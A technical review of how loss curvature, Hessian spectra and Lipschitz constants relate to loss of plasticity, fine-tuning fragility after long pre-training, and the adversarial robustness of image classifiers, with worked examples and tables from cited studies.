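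Prakash and colleagues avoid the problem with relative rank by counting the eigenvalues above a fixed threshold. Their theory uses a model that is linear in its weights and trains with squared error, so the error along each eigenvector evolves separately. After K steps with learning rate η, the fraction of the error left along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ is

(1 − ηλ)^K.

This fraction falls to γ or below only if λ is at least about −ln(γ)/(ηK), which is 0.69 when η = 0.01, K = 1,000 and γ = 0.001. Along a direction with an eigenvalue of 0.01, 90 per cent of the error would remain at the end of the task. A network can't learn a new task in time if much of the initial error lies along such directions, however many weights it has.

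Prakash and colleagues examined the full Hessian spectrum in networks learning a long series of two-class ImageNet problems. At the start of task 50, an ordinary network still had a broad range of sizeable eigenvalues. By task 300, most had shrunk towards zero, leaving a few isolated large ones, a change they call spectral collapse. The collapse came before the network failed to learn, and test accuracy was higher when more eigenvalues exceeded a threshold.

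They also proved that shuffling the pixels of MNIST images doesn't change the relevant matrix in an idealised, infinitely wide network. So the new tasks are not inherently harder to learn, and the collapse must come from how earlier training changed the weights.

Prakash and colleagues use a regulariser that combines a penalty on the squared size of the weights with a reward for high-rank features. It preserved plasticity on all four of their benchmarks. The feature-rank term alone failed on all four, while the weight penalty alone worked on most but failed on the ImageNet series. They say the weight penalty helps because it raises every eigenvalue by a constant, which keeps more of them above the threshold. This explanation is not fully convincing, because the curvature added by the penalty only pulls weights towards zero and does not help fit the new labels. A more likely reason is that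 the penalty keeps the weights small, which affects the curvature of the task's own loss. They describe their causal claim as empirical and have no results for language models.

### Whether flattening the loss helps

*Neural Network Plasticity and Loss Sharpness* (Koster and Kukla, 2024) tested two methods that seek flat minima, sharpness-aware minimisation and a penalty on the size of the gradient, and found that neither reliably improved on plain SGD. Both should have helped if high sharpness were the main cause of lost plasticity. The experiments used 100 MNIST tasks with shuffled pixels and 45 tasks that each required telling two digits apart, with ten runs per setting. At the higher of two learning rates, sharpness-aware minimisation did much worse than SGD, with an average loss of accuracy per task about 13 times as large on the shuffled digits.

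This is only weak evidence against the sharpness account. Plain SGD lost very little accuracy over the series, so the methods had little room to improve on it. The paper also doesn't report sharpness, so it is unclear whether the methods lowered it in these networks.

The two accounts are closer than they look, because the largest eigenvalue, λ₁, limits how quickly the network can learn in every other direction. At the stability limit, where the learning rate η is 2/λ₁, the fraction of error remaining after K steps along a direction with a much smaller eigenvalue λ is about e^(−2Kλ/λ₁). If λ is one hundredth of λ₁, the error remaining after 1,000 steps is negligible. If λ₁ grows a hundredfold and λ doesn't change, 82 per cent of the error remains after the same number of steps.

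Learning thus slows whether the largest eigenvalue grows or the others shrink, because it depends on the ratio between them. Neither the Hessian norm nor the number of eigenvalues above a fixed threshold captures this ratio alone. Lyle and colleagues saw the largest eigenvalues grow on an MNIST probe task, while Prakash and colleagues saw most of the other eigenvalues vanish on the ImageNet series. Measuring both changes in the same runs, along with the highest learning rate at which each network trains stably, would show which one slows learning more.

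### Longer pre-training and fine-tuning

Language models are trained in a few long stages instead of many short tasks. The estimate of forgetting still applies when training moves from one stage to the next, with the pre-training loss as the old loss.

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found that more pre-training can make fine-tuning more damaging. They fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open language model with about 1 billion parameters, to follow instructions. After fine-tuning, the version pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens scored more than 2 per cent worse on several standard benchmarks than the version pre-trained on 2.3 trillion. They called this effect catastrophic overtraining.

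In controlled experiments with much smaller models, they also added random noise to the weights instead of fine-tuning them. Noise of a given size did more damage to models that had trained for longer. Since random noise involves no new task, the growing sensitivity can't be specific to the fine-tuning data.

Longer pre-training can make a model worse after fine-tuning if it lowers the loss but makes it more sensitive to changes in the weights. Suppose it lowers the loss from 3.00 to 2.95 but doubles the loss added by a fixed change to the weights during fine-tuning, from 0.10 to 0.20. After fine-tuning, the longer-trained model has a loss of 3.15, compared with 3.10 for the model trained for less time.

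These experiments measure sensitivity to changes in the weights rather than the input, by comparing how well the original and altered models perform on the same text. A model can perform badly when noise is added to its weights and still give stable answers when a few words of a prompt change, and the reverse is also possible. Catastrophic overtraining is therefore not, by itself, evidence that longer pre-training makes a language model easier to attack.

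### The part played by learning-rate decay

Longer training usually comes with a lower learning rate, so either could cause the growing sensitivity. Rofin and colleagues argued in April 2026 that learning rate decay matters. This is consistent with behavior at the edge of stability, where a lower learning rate allows higher curvature.

Adam's ceiling on preconditioned sharpness is 38/η, so reducing η from 0.0003 to 0.00003 raises the ceiling from about 127,000 to about 1.27 million. If the curvature rises to the new ceiling, moving the weights a given distance can increase the pre-training loss by up to ten times as much. This distance gives more weight to parameters with large Adam divisors, because preconditioned sharpness measures curvature relative to those divisors.

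A higher ceiling allows this growth but does not guarantee it, and a short decay phase may end before the curvature reaches the ceiling. The effect of decay is also unconfirmed in SmolLM3, where Rofin and colleagues found similar sensitivity to weight noise with and without decay.

If the account is right, ending pre-training at a higher learning rate should make a model easier to fine-tune but leave its pre-training loss somewhat higher. The number of training tokens would then predict fragility poorly, because two models trained on equal amounts of text could differ greatly if only one had gone through a long learning-rate decay.

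The fine-tuning learning rate also matters because it helps determine how far the weights move. In the estimate of forgetting, halving that distance offsets a fourfold rise in sharpness. Comparing checkpoints at one fixed fine-tuning rate can therefore exaggerate the disadvantage of the sharper checkpoint, which might do better with smaller steps. However, smaller steps could stop the model from learning the new task fully.

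### Curvature in OLMo-2 and the choice of data

The largest models whose curvature researchers have tracked through several training stages are in the OLMo-2 family. In January 2026, Kalra and colleagues reported progressive sharpening in models with up to 7 billion parameters. They measured critical sharpness by testing how large an update can be before the loss rises. Their measurements covered pre-training and mid-training, a shorter stage that uses more carefully selected data before fine-tuning.

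These results extend the earlier findings on small networks to a realistic scale, but they don't identify the cause of the growth. The learning rate falls during mid-training while the data change, and either change could alter the curvature. Separating their effects would require some runs that change the data at a constant learning rate and others that lower the learning rate on the original data.

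Kalra and colleagues also use a version of the measure that involves two data sets. They compute an update on one and test how large it can be before the loss on the other begins to rise. For instance, before training a model on mathematics, they can test how large a step the model can take on mathematical text before its performance on general text suffers. Repeating the test with different mixtures of the two indicates how much general text to keep in the training data.

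A simplified case shows why the mixture matters so much. Suppose the gradient of the loss is (1, 0) on general text and (−0.5, 1) on mathematical text. A mixture with a share r of general text has the gradient

(r − 0.5(1 − r), 1 − r) = (1.5r − 0.5, 1 − r).

A gradient descent step lowers the loss on general text only if the first component is positive, so r must exceed one third. If r is below one third, a step of any size raises the loss on general text. If r is above five sevenths, the same happens to the loss on mathematical text. Between these values, sufficiently small steps lower both losses, and the curvature of the two losses determines how large those steps can be.

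The test takes far less compute than training a separate model on every candidate mixture, but it covers only the next step from one checkpoint. The gradients and curvature change during training, so a mixture that is safe at the start of a stage may not stay safe. Confirming that the model has learned the new material and kept the old still requires the full run.

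## Whether a rising Lipschitz constant means less robustness

A network's Lipschitz constant can keep growing within one training run and from task to task. Whether the network also becomes easier to attack depends on its margins, the gaps between its two highest scores, because an attack has to close that gap to change the prediction.

### The certified radius

Suppose a network classifies an input correctly with margin m, and someone changes the input by a Euclidean distance ε. If the network's Lipschitz constant is L, its list of scores moves by at most Lε. The most damaging way to use that movement is to lower the top score and raise the runner-up by the same amount a. The scores then move a distance of √(a² + a²) = √2·a, so a can't exceed Lε/√2, and the margin shrinks by at most 2a = √2·Lε. The prediction therefore can't change as long as

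ε < m / (√2 · L).

The right-hand side is the certified radius. *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity* (Abduweili and Liu, 2024) also gives a radius for attacks that are limited in how much they change each pixel instead of in total distance. That radius is m/(2L), with L measured in the same norm. The factor is 2 because each score can then move by the full Lε.

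Three checkpoints from a training run might have these values at one input:

| Checkpoint | Margin | L | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 10 | 0.283 |
| B | 8 | 20 | 0.283 |
| C | 6 | 30 | 0.141 |

From A to B, L doubles and the guaranteed radius stays the same. At C, L is three times its value at A but the margin is only 1.5 times as large, so the radius is half its value at A. If the margin at B had been 12, the radius would have grown to 0.424 even with L doubled.

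Each radius applies to a single input, so the average margin is not enough to judge a whole network. Suppose L rises from 10 to 20 while the margin on an easy image grows from 10 to 25 and the margin on a hard one grows from 2 to 3. The easy image's radius increases from 0.71 to 0.88, but the hard image's falls from 0.14 to 0.11. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly and whose certified radius is at least that large. It can fall even as the average radius rises.

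### Growth that changes no decision

Doubling a network's last layer doubles its Lipschitz constant L but changes no decision on any input, attacked or not. Some of the growth in L late in cross-entropy training comes from this kind of scaling. You can't distinguish this harmless growth from growth that shrinks the certified radius by plotting L alone, so it is better to track L divided by the margin.

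Larger scores can still distort measurements of robust accuracy. Most attacks follow the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and under cross-entropy this gradient shrinks roughly as e^(−m), where m is the margin. At margins above about 100, the gradient rounds to zero in single precision, so the attack has no direction to follow and a fragile network looks robust.

Robust accuracy under any particular attack is therefore only an upper limit on true robust accuracy, and can be far above it. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) describes how Croce and Hein tested 49 published defences with AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks. Robust accuracy was lower than originally reported for all but one of the defences, and more than 30 percentage points lower for eight of them.

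### Steep functions that are safe

A large margin and a small L prove that an input is safe, but a large L doesn't prove that it is vulnerable. For example, adding 100 times the brightness of the first pixel to every score of a ten-class classifier shifts all ten scores equally, so no margin changes. But if L was small before, it rises to about 316 (100 × √10), and the certified radius at a margin of 4 falls to 0.009.

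The steepest region can also lie far from the data. Suppose the margin at an input is 4 and changes at a rate of at most 5 within a distance of 1, but at a rate of 5,000 in a region far from any real image. The global rate guarantees a radius of 4/5,000 = 0.0008, while the local rate guarantees 4/5 = 0.8. Loose upper bounds on L also make the network look less robust than it is. A sampled lower bound can't replace them in the formula, because the resulting radius may be too large.

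A small L doesn't prove that a network is robust either. A network that gives every input the same scores has L = 0, but its accuracy on ten balanced classes is only about 10%. Robust accuracy can't exceed ordinary (clean) accuracy, so L and robust accuracy normally rise together early in training. In fully connected networks trained on MNIST, Abuduweili and Liu found that certified accuracy rose and then fell, while L rose throughout. They suggest that the growth of L may explain the fall, but their analysis leaves out the margins.

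### Networks of different depth and width

Abuduweili and Liu also compared trained MNIST networks of different shapes. For each network, they calculated the share of test images that would stay in the same class under any change of Euclidean length up to 1. Their method, interval bound propagation, tracks the range of values that each unit can take from layer to layer. The table shows six of their networks, including two trained with weight decay.

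| Layers | Width | Weight decay | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 128 | none | 94.2% | 86.4% | 76.0 |
| 3 | 128 | none | 95.6% | 80.6% | 89.5 |
| 4 | 128 | none | 96.5% | 58.2% | 102.5 |
| 4 | 512 | none | 97.1% | 59.3% | 94.5 |
| 4 | 128 | 0.001 | 96.2% | 67.5% | 87.0 |
| 4 | 128 | 0.01 | 94.0% | 84.1% | 40.1 |

Among nine networks of different shapes trained without weight decay, certified accuracy fell with every increase in L, apart from one tie. But L doesn't account for the size of the differences in accuracy. The three-layer network and the four-layer network with mild weight decay have almost the same L, yet their certified accuracies are 13 points apart. The four-layer network with strong weight decay has about half the L of the two-layer network and still has a lower certified accuracy.

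The verification method may partly explain this. Interval bounds become looser with each layer, so a deeper network can lose certified accuracy without becoming easier to attack. At L = 76, the formula requires a margin of at least 107 for a radius of 1, and Abuduweili and Liu don't report margins, so it is also unclear how much L alone could certify.

They say the increase of L with depth supports a formula they derived for networks with random weights. In that formula, L grows with depth only if the initial weights are more than twice their usual size. At the usual size, which these runs appear to have used, each added layer should make L smaller. The increase must therefore come from training, which fits Khromov and Singh's finding that training reverses the effect of depth.

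### SGD and adaptive optimisers

Comparing optimisers avoids the problem of different architectures. *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods* (Ma, Pan and Farahmand, 2023) compares networks trained on seven data sets with SGD, Adam and RMSProp, which rescales gradients much as Adam does. The results are averaged over three runs per setting. The networks had similar accuracy on clean inputs, but those trained with SGD were far more accurate on inputs with random noise or adversarial changes. The networks trained with Adam and RMSProp often had larger Lipschitz constants than the SGD networks, which is consistent with Khromov and Singh's comparison of Adam and SGD.

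Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to information the task doesn't require. Removing some frequencies, meaning patterns of a particular fineness, from the training images barely changed test accuracy. The loss therefore has little effect on how a network responds to those patterns, and the response depends mostly on the optimiser.

A linear model shows how this can happen. Suppose an input has one feature equal to 1 and 99 features equal to 0.01, the target output is 1, and all weights start at zero. Gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its feature, so the small features get tiny weights and the weight vector ends with length about 1. Sign gradient descent, which Ma and colleagues use as a simplified version of Adam, moves every weight by the same amount, so all 100 weights end near 0.5 and the vector has length about 5. Both models fit the example exactly. But a linear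 model's Lipschitz constant is the length of its weight vector, so an input change of a given size can move the second model's output about five times as far as it can move the first's.

This is better evidence than a comparison of architectures, but it doesn't isolate the effect of L. The optimiser can also change the margins and which features a network relies on, and either change could affect robustness.

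### Capacity under adversarial training

Adversarial training is harder than ordinary training and benefits from larger networks. But in *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) proved that an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant L rises with both width and depth. They then adversarially trained 125 versions of a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, each with a different combination of block counts across its three stages. They measured robust accuracy with 20 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly moves an image in the direction that raises the loss. The attack could change each pixel by at most 8/255 of the brightness range.

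Some networks with 20 million weights were more robust than networks with over 80 million. Robust accuracy varied by about 6 percentage points among networks with about 20 million weights. Removing blocks from the last stage improved robustness, while removing them from either of the first two stages reduced it. The most robust network had 22 million weights, about half as many as the standard version, which ranked 45th.

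Huang and colleagues' bound doesn't explain why the location of the blocks matters. If all weights have the same variance, a layer in the first stage multiplies the bound by about twice as much as a layer in the last stage, because the early layers work at a higher image resolution. Extra depth in the first stage should therefore do the most harm, but it helped. The early layers may provide capacity that adversarial training needs, which could outweigh the larger bound.

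The theoretical effect of width also depends on how large the weights are. Huang and colleagues keep the variance of each weight fixed as the network gets wider. With a standard deviation of 0.1, going from 100 to 400 units per layer raises each layer's factor in the bound from 2 to 4. Standard initialisation gives wider layers smaller weights, so at 400 units the standard deviation would be 0.05 and the factor would stay at 2. This difference in assumptions helps explain why Abuduweili and Liu could find smaller Lipschitz constants in wider networks.

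### The law of robustness

Theorems known as the law of robustness also connect network size with L. Bubeck and Sellke proved in 2021 that, for certain data distributions, fitting noisy labels with a smooth function takes many more weights than fitting them without requiring smoothness. Keeping L moderate requires at least on the order of nd weights, where n is the number of training examples and d is the number of input dimensions. For CIFAR-10, nd is about 154 million.

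Wu and colleagues later proved a lower bound on L that grows in proportion to n^(1/d) for any distribution of bounded inputs. The bound grows very slowly in high dimensions. With 20 dimensions, doubling it takes about a million times as much data.

*Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) connects these results with robust loss, the loss after the worst input change of length at most ρ. Suppose the labels contain noise with variance σ² and a network with Lipschitz constant L fits its training labels exactly. Within a distance ρ of a training input, the network's output differs from that input's label by at most Lρ, so its robust squared loss on the training data is at most (Lρ)². On new data, no network can have an expected loss below σ². The expected loss on new data therefore exceeds the robust training loss by at least σ² − (Lρ)².

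With σ² = 0.25, ρ = 0.1 and L = 2, the gap is at least 0.21, and it can disappear only when L reaches σ/ρ = 5. But functions with a small L can't have a large gap when there is enough training data, so a network that fits the noise must have a larger L.

When More and colleagues consider all functions with a given Lipschitz constant, the lower bound on L still grows as n^(1/d). When they consider only functions with a small robust loss, the bound also depends on ρ, and in the example with exact fitting it levels off at 5 as the amount of data increases.

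The theorems give a lower limit on how steep a function must be to fit noisy labels. They don't show that an attack will succeed at a typical input, because a steep function can still have large margins there. More and colleagues cover only squared error and did not test their results on trained networks.

### Fisher information as a predictor

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) propose a measure that combines steepness with confidence in *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*. The measure is the largest eigenvalue of F, the Fisher information matrix with respect to the input. For a small change δ to the input, ½·δᵀFδ approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the class probabilities before and after the change. With two classes, the measure equals p(1 − p)·K², where p is the probability of the predicted class and K is the steepest rate at which the margin changes.

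If K has its maximum value of √2·L at the three checkpoints above, the measure is 3.5 at A, 0.27 at B and 4.4 at C. A lower value is supposed to be safer, so the measure is correctly highest at C, the worst checkpoint. But it is 13 times higher at A than at B, although the two may make the same decision on every input. L misleads in the opposite direction, since it is twice as high at B as at A.

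Zhang and colleagues tested their measure on four CIFAR-10 networks with 500 images. They used PGD and the Carlini–Wagner (C&W) attack, which searches for the smallest change that causes an error. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Network | Local L | Fisher measure | C&W success | PGD success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 0.47 | 2.18 | 54.6% | 94.8% |
| ResNet18 | 0.29 | 0.77 | 23.0% | 89.2% |
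| Vision transformer | 0.25 | 0.61 | 39.4% | 97.0% |
| VGG16 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 14.3% | 56.0% |

The Fisher measure ranks the four networks in the same order as the local Lipschitz constant. Both rank the vision transformer second for robustness, but PGD succeeded against it more often than against any other network. Zhang and colleagues discount the PGD results because they had used a different attack in training, but a measure claimed to be independent of the attack should also predict robustness to an unfamiliar one. Averaging the reciprocal of the Fisher measure instead gave the same order as the C&W results, but a random ranking of four networks would match one time in 24.

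Across data sets, a higher L went with more robustness, not less. For ResNet18, the local constant was 0.17 on ImageNet, 0.29 on CIFAR-100 and 0.57 on a medical data set, and the C&W attack succeeded on 95, 62 and 37 per cent of images respectively. Image size is one possible reason. Changing every value in a 32 × 32 colour image by 8/255 moves the image a Euclidean distance of 1.7, but the same change to a 224 × 224 image moves it 12. Margins can also differ between data sets.

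### Lowering the constant during training

Experiments that deliberately lower L test more directly whether it affects robustness. In Abuduweili and Liu's four-layer network, strong weight decay cut L by more than half, raised certified accuracy by 26 percentage points and lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points. Mild weight decay raised certified accuracy by 9 points and lowered clean accuracy by 0.3. But smaller weights also tighten the interval bounds and shrink the margins, so the lower L may not account for all of the improvement.

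Spectral normalisation divides each layer's weight matrix by its largest singular value, which caps the product bound at 1 in a plain ReLU network. Applying it only after training doesn't improve robustness in a ReLU network without biases, because every score shrinks by the same factor and every decision stays the same. In the earlier example with W₁ = diag(3, 0.1) and W₂ = diag(0.1, 3), it divides every score by 9 and lowers the Lipschitz constant from 0.3 to 0.033. The cap helps only during training, when it stops the network from lowering the loss just by enlarging its scores. To lower the loss further, the network has to move its decision boundaries away from the training data.

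The cap also limits how confidently the network can fit its data. Suppose two inputs from different classes are 0.5 apart and L is at most 1. Their margins can total at most √2 × 0.5 = 0.71. With two classes, the average cross-entropy loss on the pair is then at least 0.53, even if both predictions are correct. Scaling up the scores inside the loss removes this lower bound without changing any decision or certified radius. Huang and colleagues also cite work that found theoretical and practical limitations in several early methods of constraining L.

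The normalised example wastes much of its allowance, because its true Lipschitz constant is 0.033 and the cap is 1. Networks with a built-in Lipschitz limit can reduce this waste by using orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve length in every direction. Luo and colleagues describe several ways to produce them. The Cayley transform starts with a matrix B whose transpose is −B and computes

(I + ½B)(I − ½B)⁻¹,

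which is always orthogonal, so training can adjust B freely. In two dimensions, if the off-diagonal entries of B are 2 and −2, the result is a rotation by 90 degrees.

Björck's method instead moves an existing matrix step by step towards the nearest orthogonal one. For a single positive weight w, its simplest version replaces w with w(1 + ½(1 − w²)), so 0.8 becomes 0.944 and then 0.995. If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the whole network, and each image's certified radius is at least its margin divided by √2. This bound can be computed with one forward pass, without running an adversarial attack.

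### Prototype classifiers with a Lipschitz penalty

A classifier that assigns each input to the class of the nearest stored prototype has a simpler built-in limit. Moving the input by ε changes its distance to any prototype by at most ε. If the nearest prototype of the correct class is 2 away and the nearest of any other class is 5 away, the prediction can't change until the input has moved at least 1.5, half the difference.

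Khan and colleagues cite such a classifier by Voráček and Hein, which reached 80.3 per cent clean accuracy and 40.5 per cent certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. It used a learned measure of visual similarity as its distance, so its guarantee doesn't translate directly into a Euclidean radius.

Khan and colleagues use an embedding network to turn each image into a list of features, which the classifier compares with the features of one prototype per class. If the embedding network has Lipschitz constant L, a guaranteed radius of ε in feature space becomes a guaranteed radius of ε/L for the image. To keep L low, they add random noise to each training image and penalise the network when the features move more than 0.032 times as far as the image. Lowering L does not always increase the guaranteed radius for the image, because it can also bring the features of different classes closer together and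 so shrink ε.

The table shows results for the prototype classifier without and with the penalty, averaged over five splits of the data. Attack distance is the average Euclidean size of the change the C&W attack used to alter the prediction. Imagenette is a subset of ImageNet with ten easy classes.

| Data set | Clean accuracy without | Clean accuracy with | Attack distance without | Attack distance with |
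|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.8% | 98.1% | 1.57 | 2.93 |
| CIFAR-10 | 79.2% | 76.5% | 0.194 | 0.194 |
| Imagenette | 76.4% | 67.2% | 0.387 | 0.414 |

On MNIST, the penalty nearly doubled the attack distance with no loss of clean accuracy. When PGD could change each pixel by up to 0.2, the penalised prototype classifier kept about 53 per cent accuracy, while every network without the penalty fell almost to zero. The penalty also raised the attack distance from 0.91 to 1.79 with an ordinary linear output layer, so the gain doesn't depend on prototypes. These results are good evidence that limiting steepness near the data can make a small network harder to attack on an easy task.

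The benefit was much less clear on harder images. On CIFAR-10, the penalty improved accuracy under PGD but not the C&W attack distance. Both results could be correct, since the two attacks measure the size of a change differently, but PGD may also have missed some adversarial examples. On Imagenette, the penalty lowered clean accuracy by 9 points, and the increase in attack distance was within one standard deviation.

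Khan and colleagues also warn about a mistake in their early experiments, where the attack maximised the full training loss, including the Lipschitz penalty, instead of the classification loss alone. The penalty weakened the attack and made the networks look much more robust than they were.

The CIFAR-10 experiment is a weak test of what a low L would achieve, because training did not enforce the limit there. At the end of training, 95 per cent of the noisy pairs still violated it, compared with 25 per cent on MNIST. On average, features moved 0.081 times as far as the image on CIFAR-10, about 2.5 times the limit of 0.032, and 0.028 times as far on MNIST. Both figures are averages over random directions, and an attack can choose a much steeper direction, so the ratio ε/0.032 is not a certified radius on either data set.

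## Whether high loss curvature means less robustness

Yao and colleagues found in 2018 that networks at sharper minima were far easier to fool than networks at flatter ones. The connection is not obvious, because the loss curvature here is measured with respect to the weights, and an attacker changes only the input.

### Batch size, sharpness and attacks

They varied the batch size, because large batches tend to lead SGD to sharper minima. Their main network, C1, has two convolutional layers with batch normalisation, followed by fully connected layers. They trained it on CIFAR-10 without weight decay or dropout until the training loss reached 0.001 or less, then computed the sharpness by power iteration. They then attacked each network with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). FGSM computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image once, then changes every pixel value by ε in whichever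 direction raises the loss.

| Batch size | Sharpness (training loss) | Clean test accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.01 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.64 | 77.68% | 42.70% | 30.38% |
| 32 | 0.97 | 76.77% | 43.30% | 31.23% |
| 64 | 0.77 | 77.32% | 44.76% | 32.59% |
| 128 | 1.33 | 78.84% | 39.09% | 25.2% |
| 256 | 3.34 | 78.54% | 34.94% | 19.99% |
| 512 | 16.88 | 79.25% | 25.08% | 12.94% |
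| 1,024 | 51.67 | 78.50% | 21.57% | 8.40% |
| 2,048 | 80.18 | 77.31% | 16.31% | 3.77% |

From the smallest batch size to the largest, sharpness rises 125-fold and robust accuracy at ε = 0.02 falls from 30.38 to 3.77 per cent. Clean accuracy hardly changes, so the drop in robustness can't be explained by the large-batch networks having learned less.

The pattern does not hold among the smallest batches. The network trained with batches of 64 was slightly sharper than the one trained with batches of 16, but its robust accuracy was 2.2 points higher. Differences this small may be noise.

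Other networks showed the same trend, but the size of the effect varied widely. In C2, a deeper network for CIFAR-10, increasing the batch size from 256 to 2,048 raised sharpness sevenfold, from 0.62 to 4.30, and cut robust accuracy at ε = 0.02 from 38 to 16 per cent. On MNIST, a 90-fold rise in sharpness lowered robust accuracy at ε = 0.1 by only 12 points, from 85 to 73 per cent. For a ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, a 50-fold rise lowered robust accuracy at ε = 0.02 by 6 points. (The CIFAR-100 results for batch sizes of 256 and 512 have the same sharpness and test accuracies to the last digit, which looks like a copying error.) The rise in sharpness alone therefore doesn't predict how much robustness a network has lost.

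### The input Hessian as a predictor

One possible explanation is that a loss that curves sharply in the weights also curves sharply in the input. Yao and colleagues checked this by computing the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian and the length of the input gradient. The table compares two pairs of their networks on both measures, computed on test images.

| Network and batch size | Sharpness | Input-Hessian eigenvalue | Input gradient | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.02 |
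|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1, 32 | 0.97 | 234.5 | 23.55 | 31% |
| C1, 512 | 16.88 | 100.0 | 10.42 | 13% |
| C2, 256 | 0.62 | 704.0 | 41.95 | 38% |
| C2, 2,048 | 4.30 | 260.0 | 17.94 | 16% |

In both pairs, the network that was easier to attack had smaller input curvature and a smaller input gradient. Across all their runs, Yao and colleagues found no consistent relationship between either measure and robust accuracy. They suggest that large-batch networks may have less stable decision boundaries, but they didn't measure how far the images were from those boundaries.

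The structure of the input Hessian helps explain why it fails. The scores of a ReLU network are linear in the input on each region where the same units are on, so all the curvature comes from the cost function. If J is the input Jacobian of the scores and C holds the second derivatives of the cross-entropy with respect to the scores, the input Hessian is

JᵀCJ.

With two classes, the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian equals the Fisher measure from the previous section, so a confident network can have a tiny input Hessian even when its scores change steeply with the input.

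Input curvature is more useful when it describes the margin instead of the loss. Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, derived a certified radius for networks with smooth activation functions. Let m be the margin over a rival class, g the length of the margin's gradient at the input, and M a bound on how fast that gradient can change as the input moves. The rival class can't overtake the correct one until the input has moved by at least

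(√(g² + 2Mm) − g) / M.

With m = 4 and g = 5, the radius is 0.70 for M = 2, 0.52 for M = 10 and 0.24 for M = 100. Suppose the Lipschitz constant alone guarantees a radius of 0.283, as at checkpoint A in the previous section. The curvature bound then guarantees a larger radius only if M is below about 65. Doubling every score makes the model more confident, but it also doubles m, g and M, so the radius doesn't change. Low curvature isn't enough to make a steep function robust. With m = 4 and g = 14.1, the radius is at most 0.28 even when the curvature is zero.

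Training for robustness can still lower the loss's input curvature. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) reports smaller top eigenvalues of the input Hessian in ResNet18 networks trained with a loss designed to improve robustness. That training targets the network's response to altered inputs, whereas Yao and colleagues changed only the batch size. Low input curvature may therefore accompany robustness gained this way but not be a reliable sign of robustness in general.

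### Limits of the batch-size experiment

Yao and colleagues warn that the weight Hessian and robustness have no general connection, and give least squares as a counterexample. With one weight θ and loss ½(θx − y)², the second derivative is x² with respect to the weight and θ² with respect to the input. At x = 1, fitting a target of 2 requires θ = 2, and fitting a target of 4 requires θ = 4. The weight curvature is 1 in both cases, but the input curvature rises from 4 to 16 and the model's Lipschitz constant doubles.

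Batch size, rather than sharpness, could also explain the correlation in their deep networks. It changes the noise in each gradient and the number of steps needed to reach the target loss, and either could affect the margins or the features the network relies on. Each row of the first table is a separately trained network, so the comparison shows that large-batch training produced networks that were both sharper and easier to attack, but not that making a given network sharper would make it easier to attack. Rescaling weights between layers can make a network sharper without making it easier to attack.

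FGSM is also a weak attack by later standards because it uses only one gradient. Yao and colleagues say that a ten-step version made no difference in the batch-size comparison. But in another of their CIFAR-10 networks, accuracy was 15.25 per cent under FGSM and 4.46 per cent under the ten-step version. On MNIST, accuracy was higher under the ten-step version (77.27 per cent) than under FGSM (60.37 per cent), which suggests that the ten-step attack wasn't well tuned.

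AutoAttack is more reliable, but at a standard attack size it may lower accuracy too far for the networks to be compared. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found that AutoAttack reduced nearly all image classifiers without adversarial training to below 10 per cent accuracy. The networks in the batch-size comparison also had no adversarial training, so a fairer repeat would use a strong attack limited to small changes to the image.

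### Sharper minima under larger attack budgets

Two studies seem to find opposite effects of adversarial training on curvature. Yao and colleagues continued training existing networks on adversarial examples, for five epochs on MNIST or ten on CIFAR-10, and found that their Hessian eigenvalues fell noticeably. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, varied the adversarial budget, which is the largest change the simulated attacker can make to each pixel during training. They found that larger budgets led to sharper minima in ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. The estimated top 20 Hessian eigenvalues increased with the budget, even after dividing by the typical size of the loss at random weights.

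The two groups measured different losses. Yao and colleagues used the clean loss, on unaltered images. Liu and colleagues used the adversarial loss, which replaces each image with the worst one within the budget. If g(x, θ) is the loss of a network with weights θ on input x, its adversarial loss is

g_ε(x, θ) = max g(x′, θ), over all x′ within ε of x.

Even with the same weights, the clean and adversarial losses can have very different curvature. Take a two-class model with one weight, θ = 8, and a correctly classified input x = 1. The clean loss, log(1 + e^(−θx)), has a second derivative of 0.0003 with respect to θ. An attacker with a budget of 0.25 lowers the input to 0.75, which raises the second derivative to 0.0014. A budget of 0.5 raises it to 0.0044. The attack moves the example closer to the decision boundary, where cross-entropy is more curved.

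The worst input can also jump as the weights change. In the same model, the attacker lowers the input if θ is slightly positive and raises it if θ is slightly negative, so the slope of the adversarial loss jumps by exactly ε at θ = 0. Liu and colleagues proved that, for smooth networks, the gradients of the adversarial loss at two settings of the weights can differ by an amount proportional to the attacker's budget, however close the settings are.

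They also looked for these jumps in trained networks. The adversarial examples changed dramatically when they moved the weights in opposite directions along the top eigenvector, but stayed much the same when they moved the weights along random directions. Many published Hessians would miss part of this effect because, as *On the Escaping Efficiency of Distributed Adversarial Training Algorithms* (2025) points out, researchers generally hold the adversarial examples fixed when they differentiate.

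The findings don't contradict each other because they concern different losses. Robust training can flatten the clean loss while a larger budget sharpens the adversarial loss. This doesn't establish that both happen in the same network, but measuring both Hessians in the same networks as the budget grows would test it directly. When networks are trained under different budgets, a high Hessian norm of the adversarial loss doesn't indicate less robustness, because a larger budget is meant to produce resistance to larger attacks.

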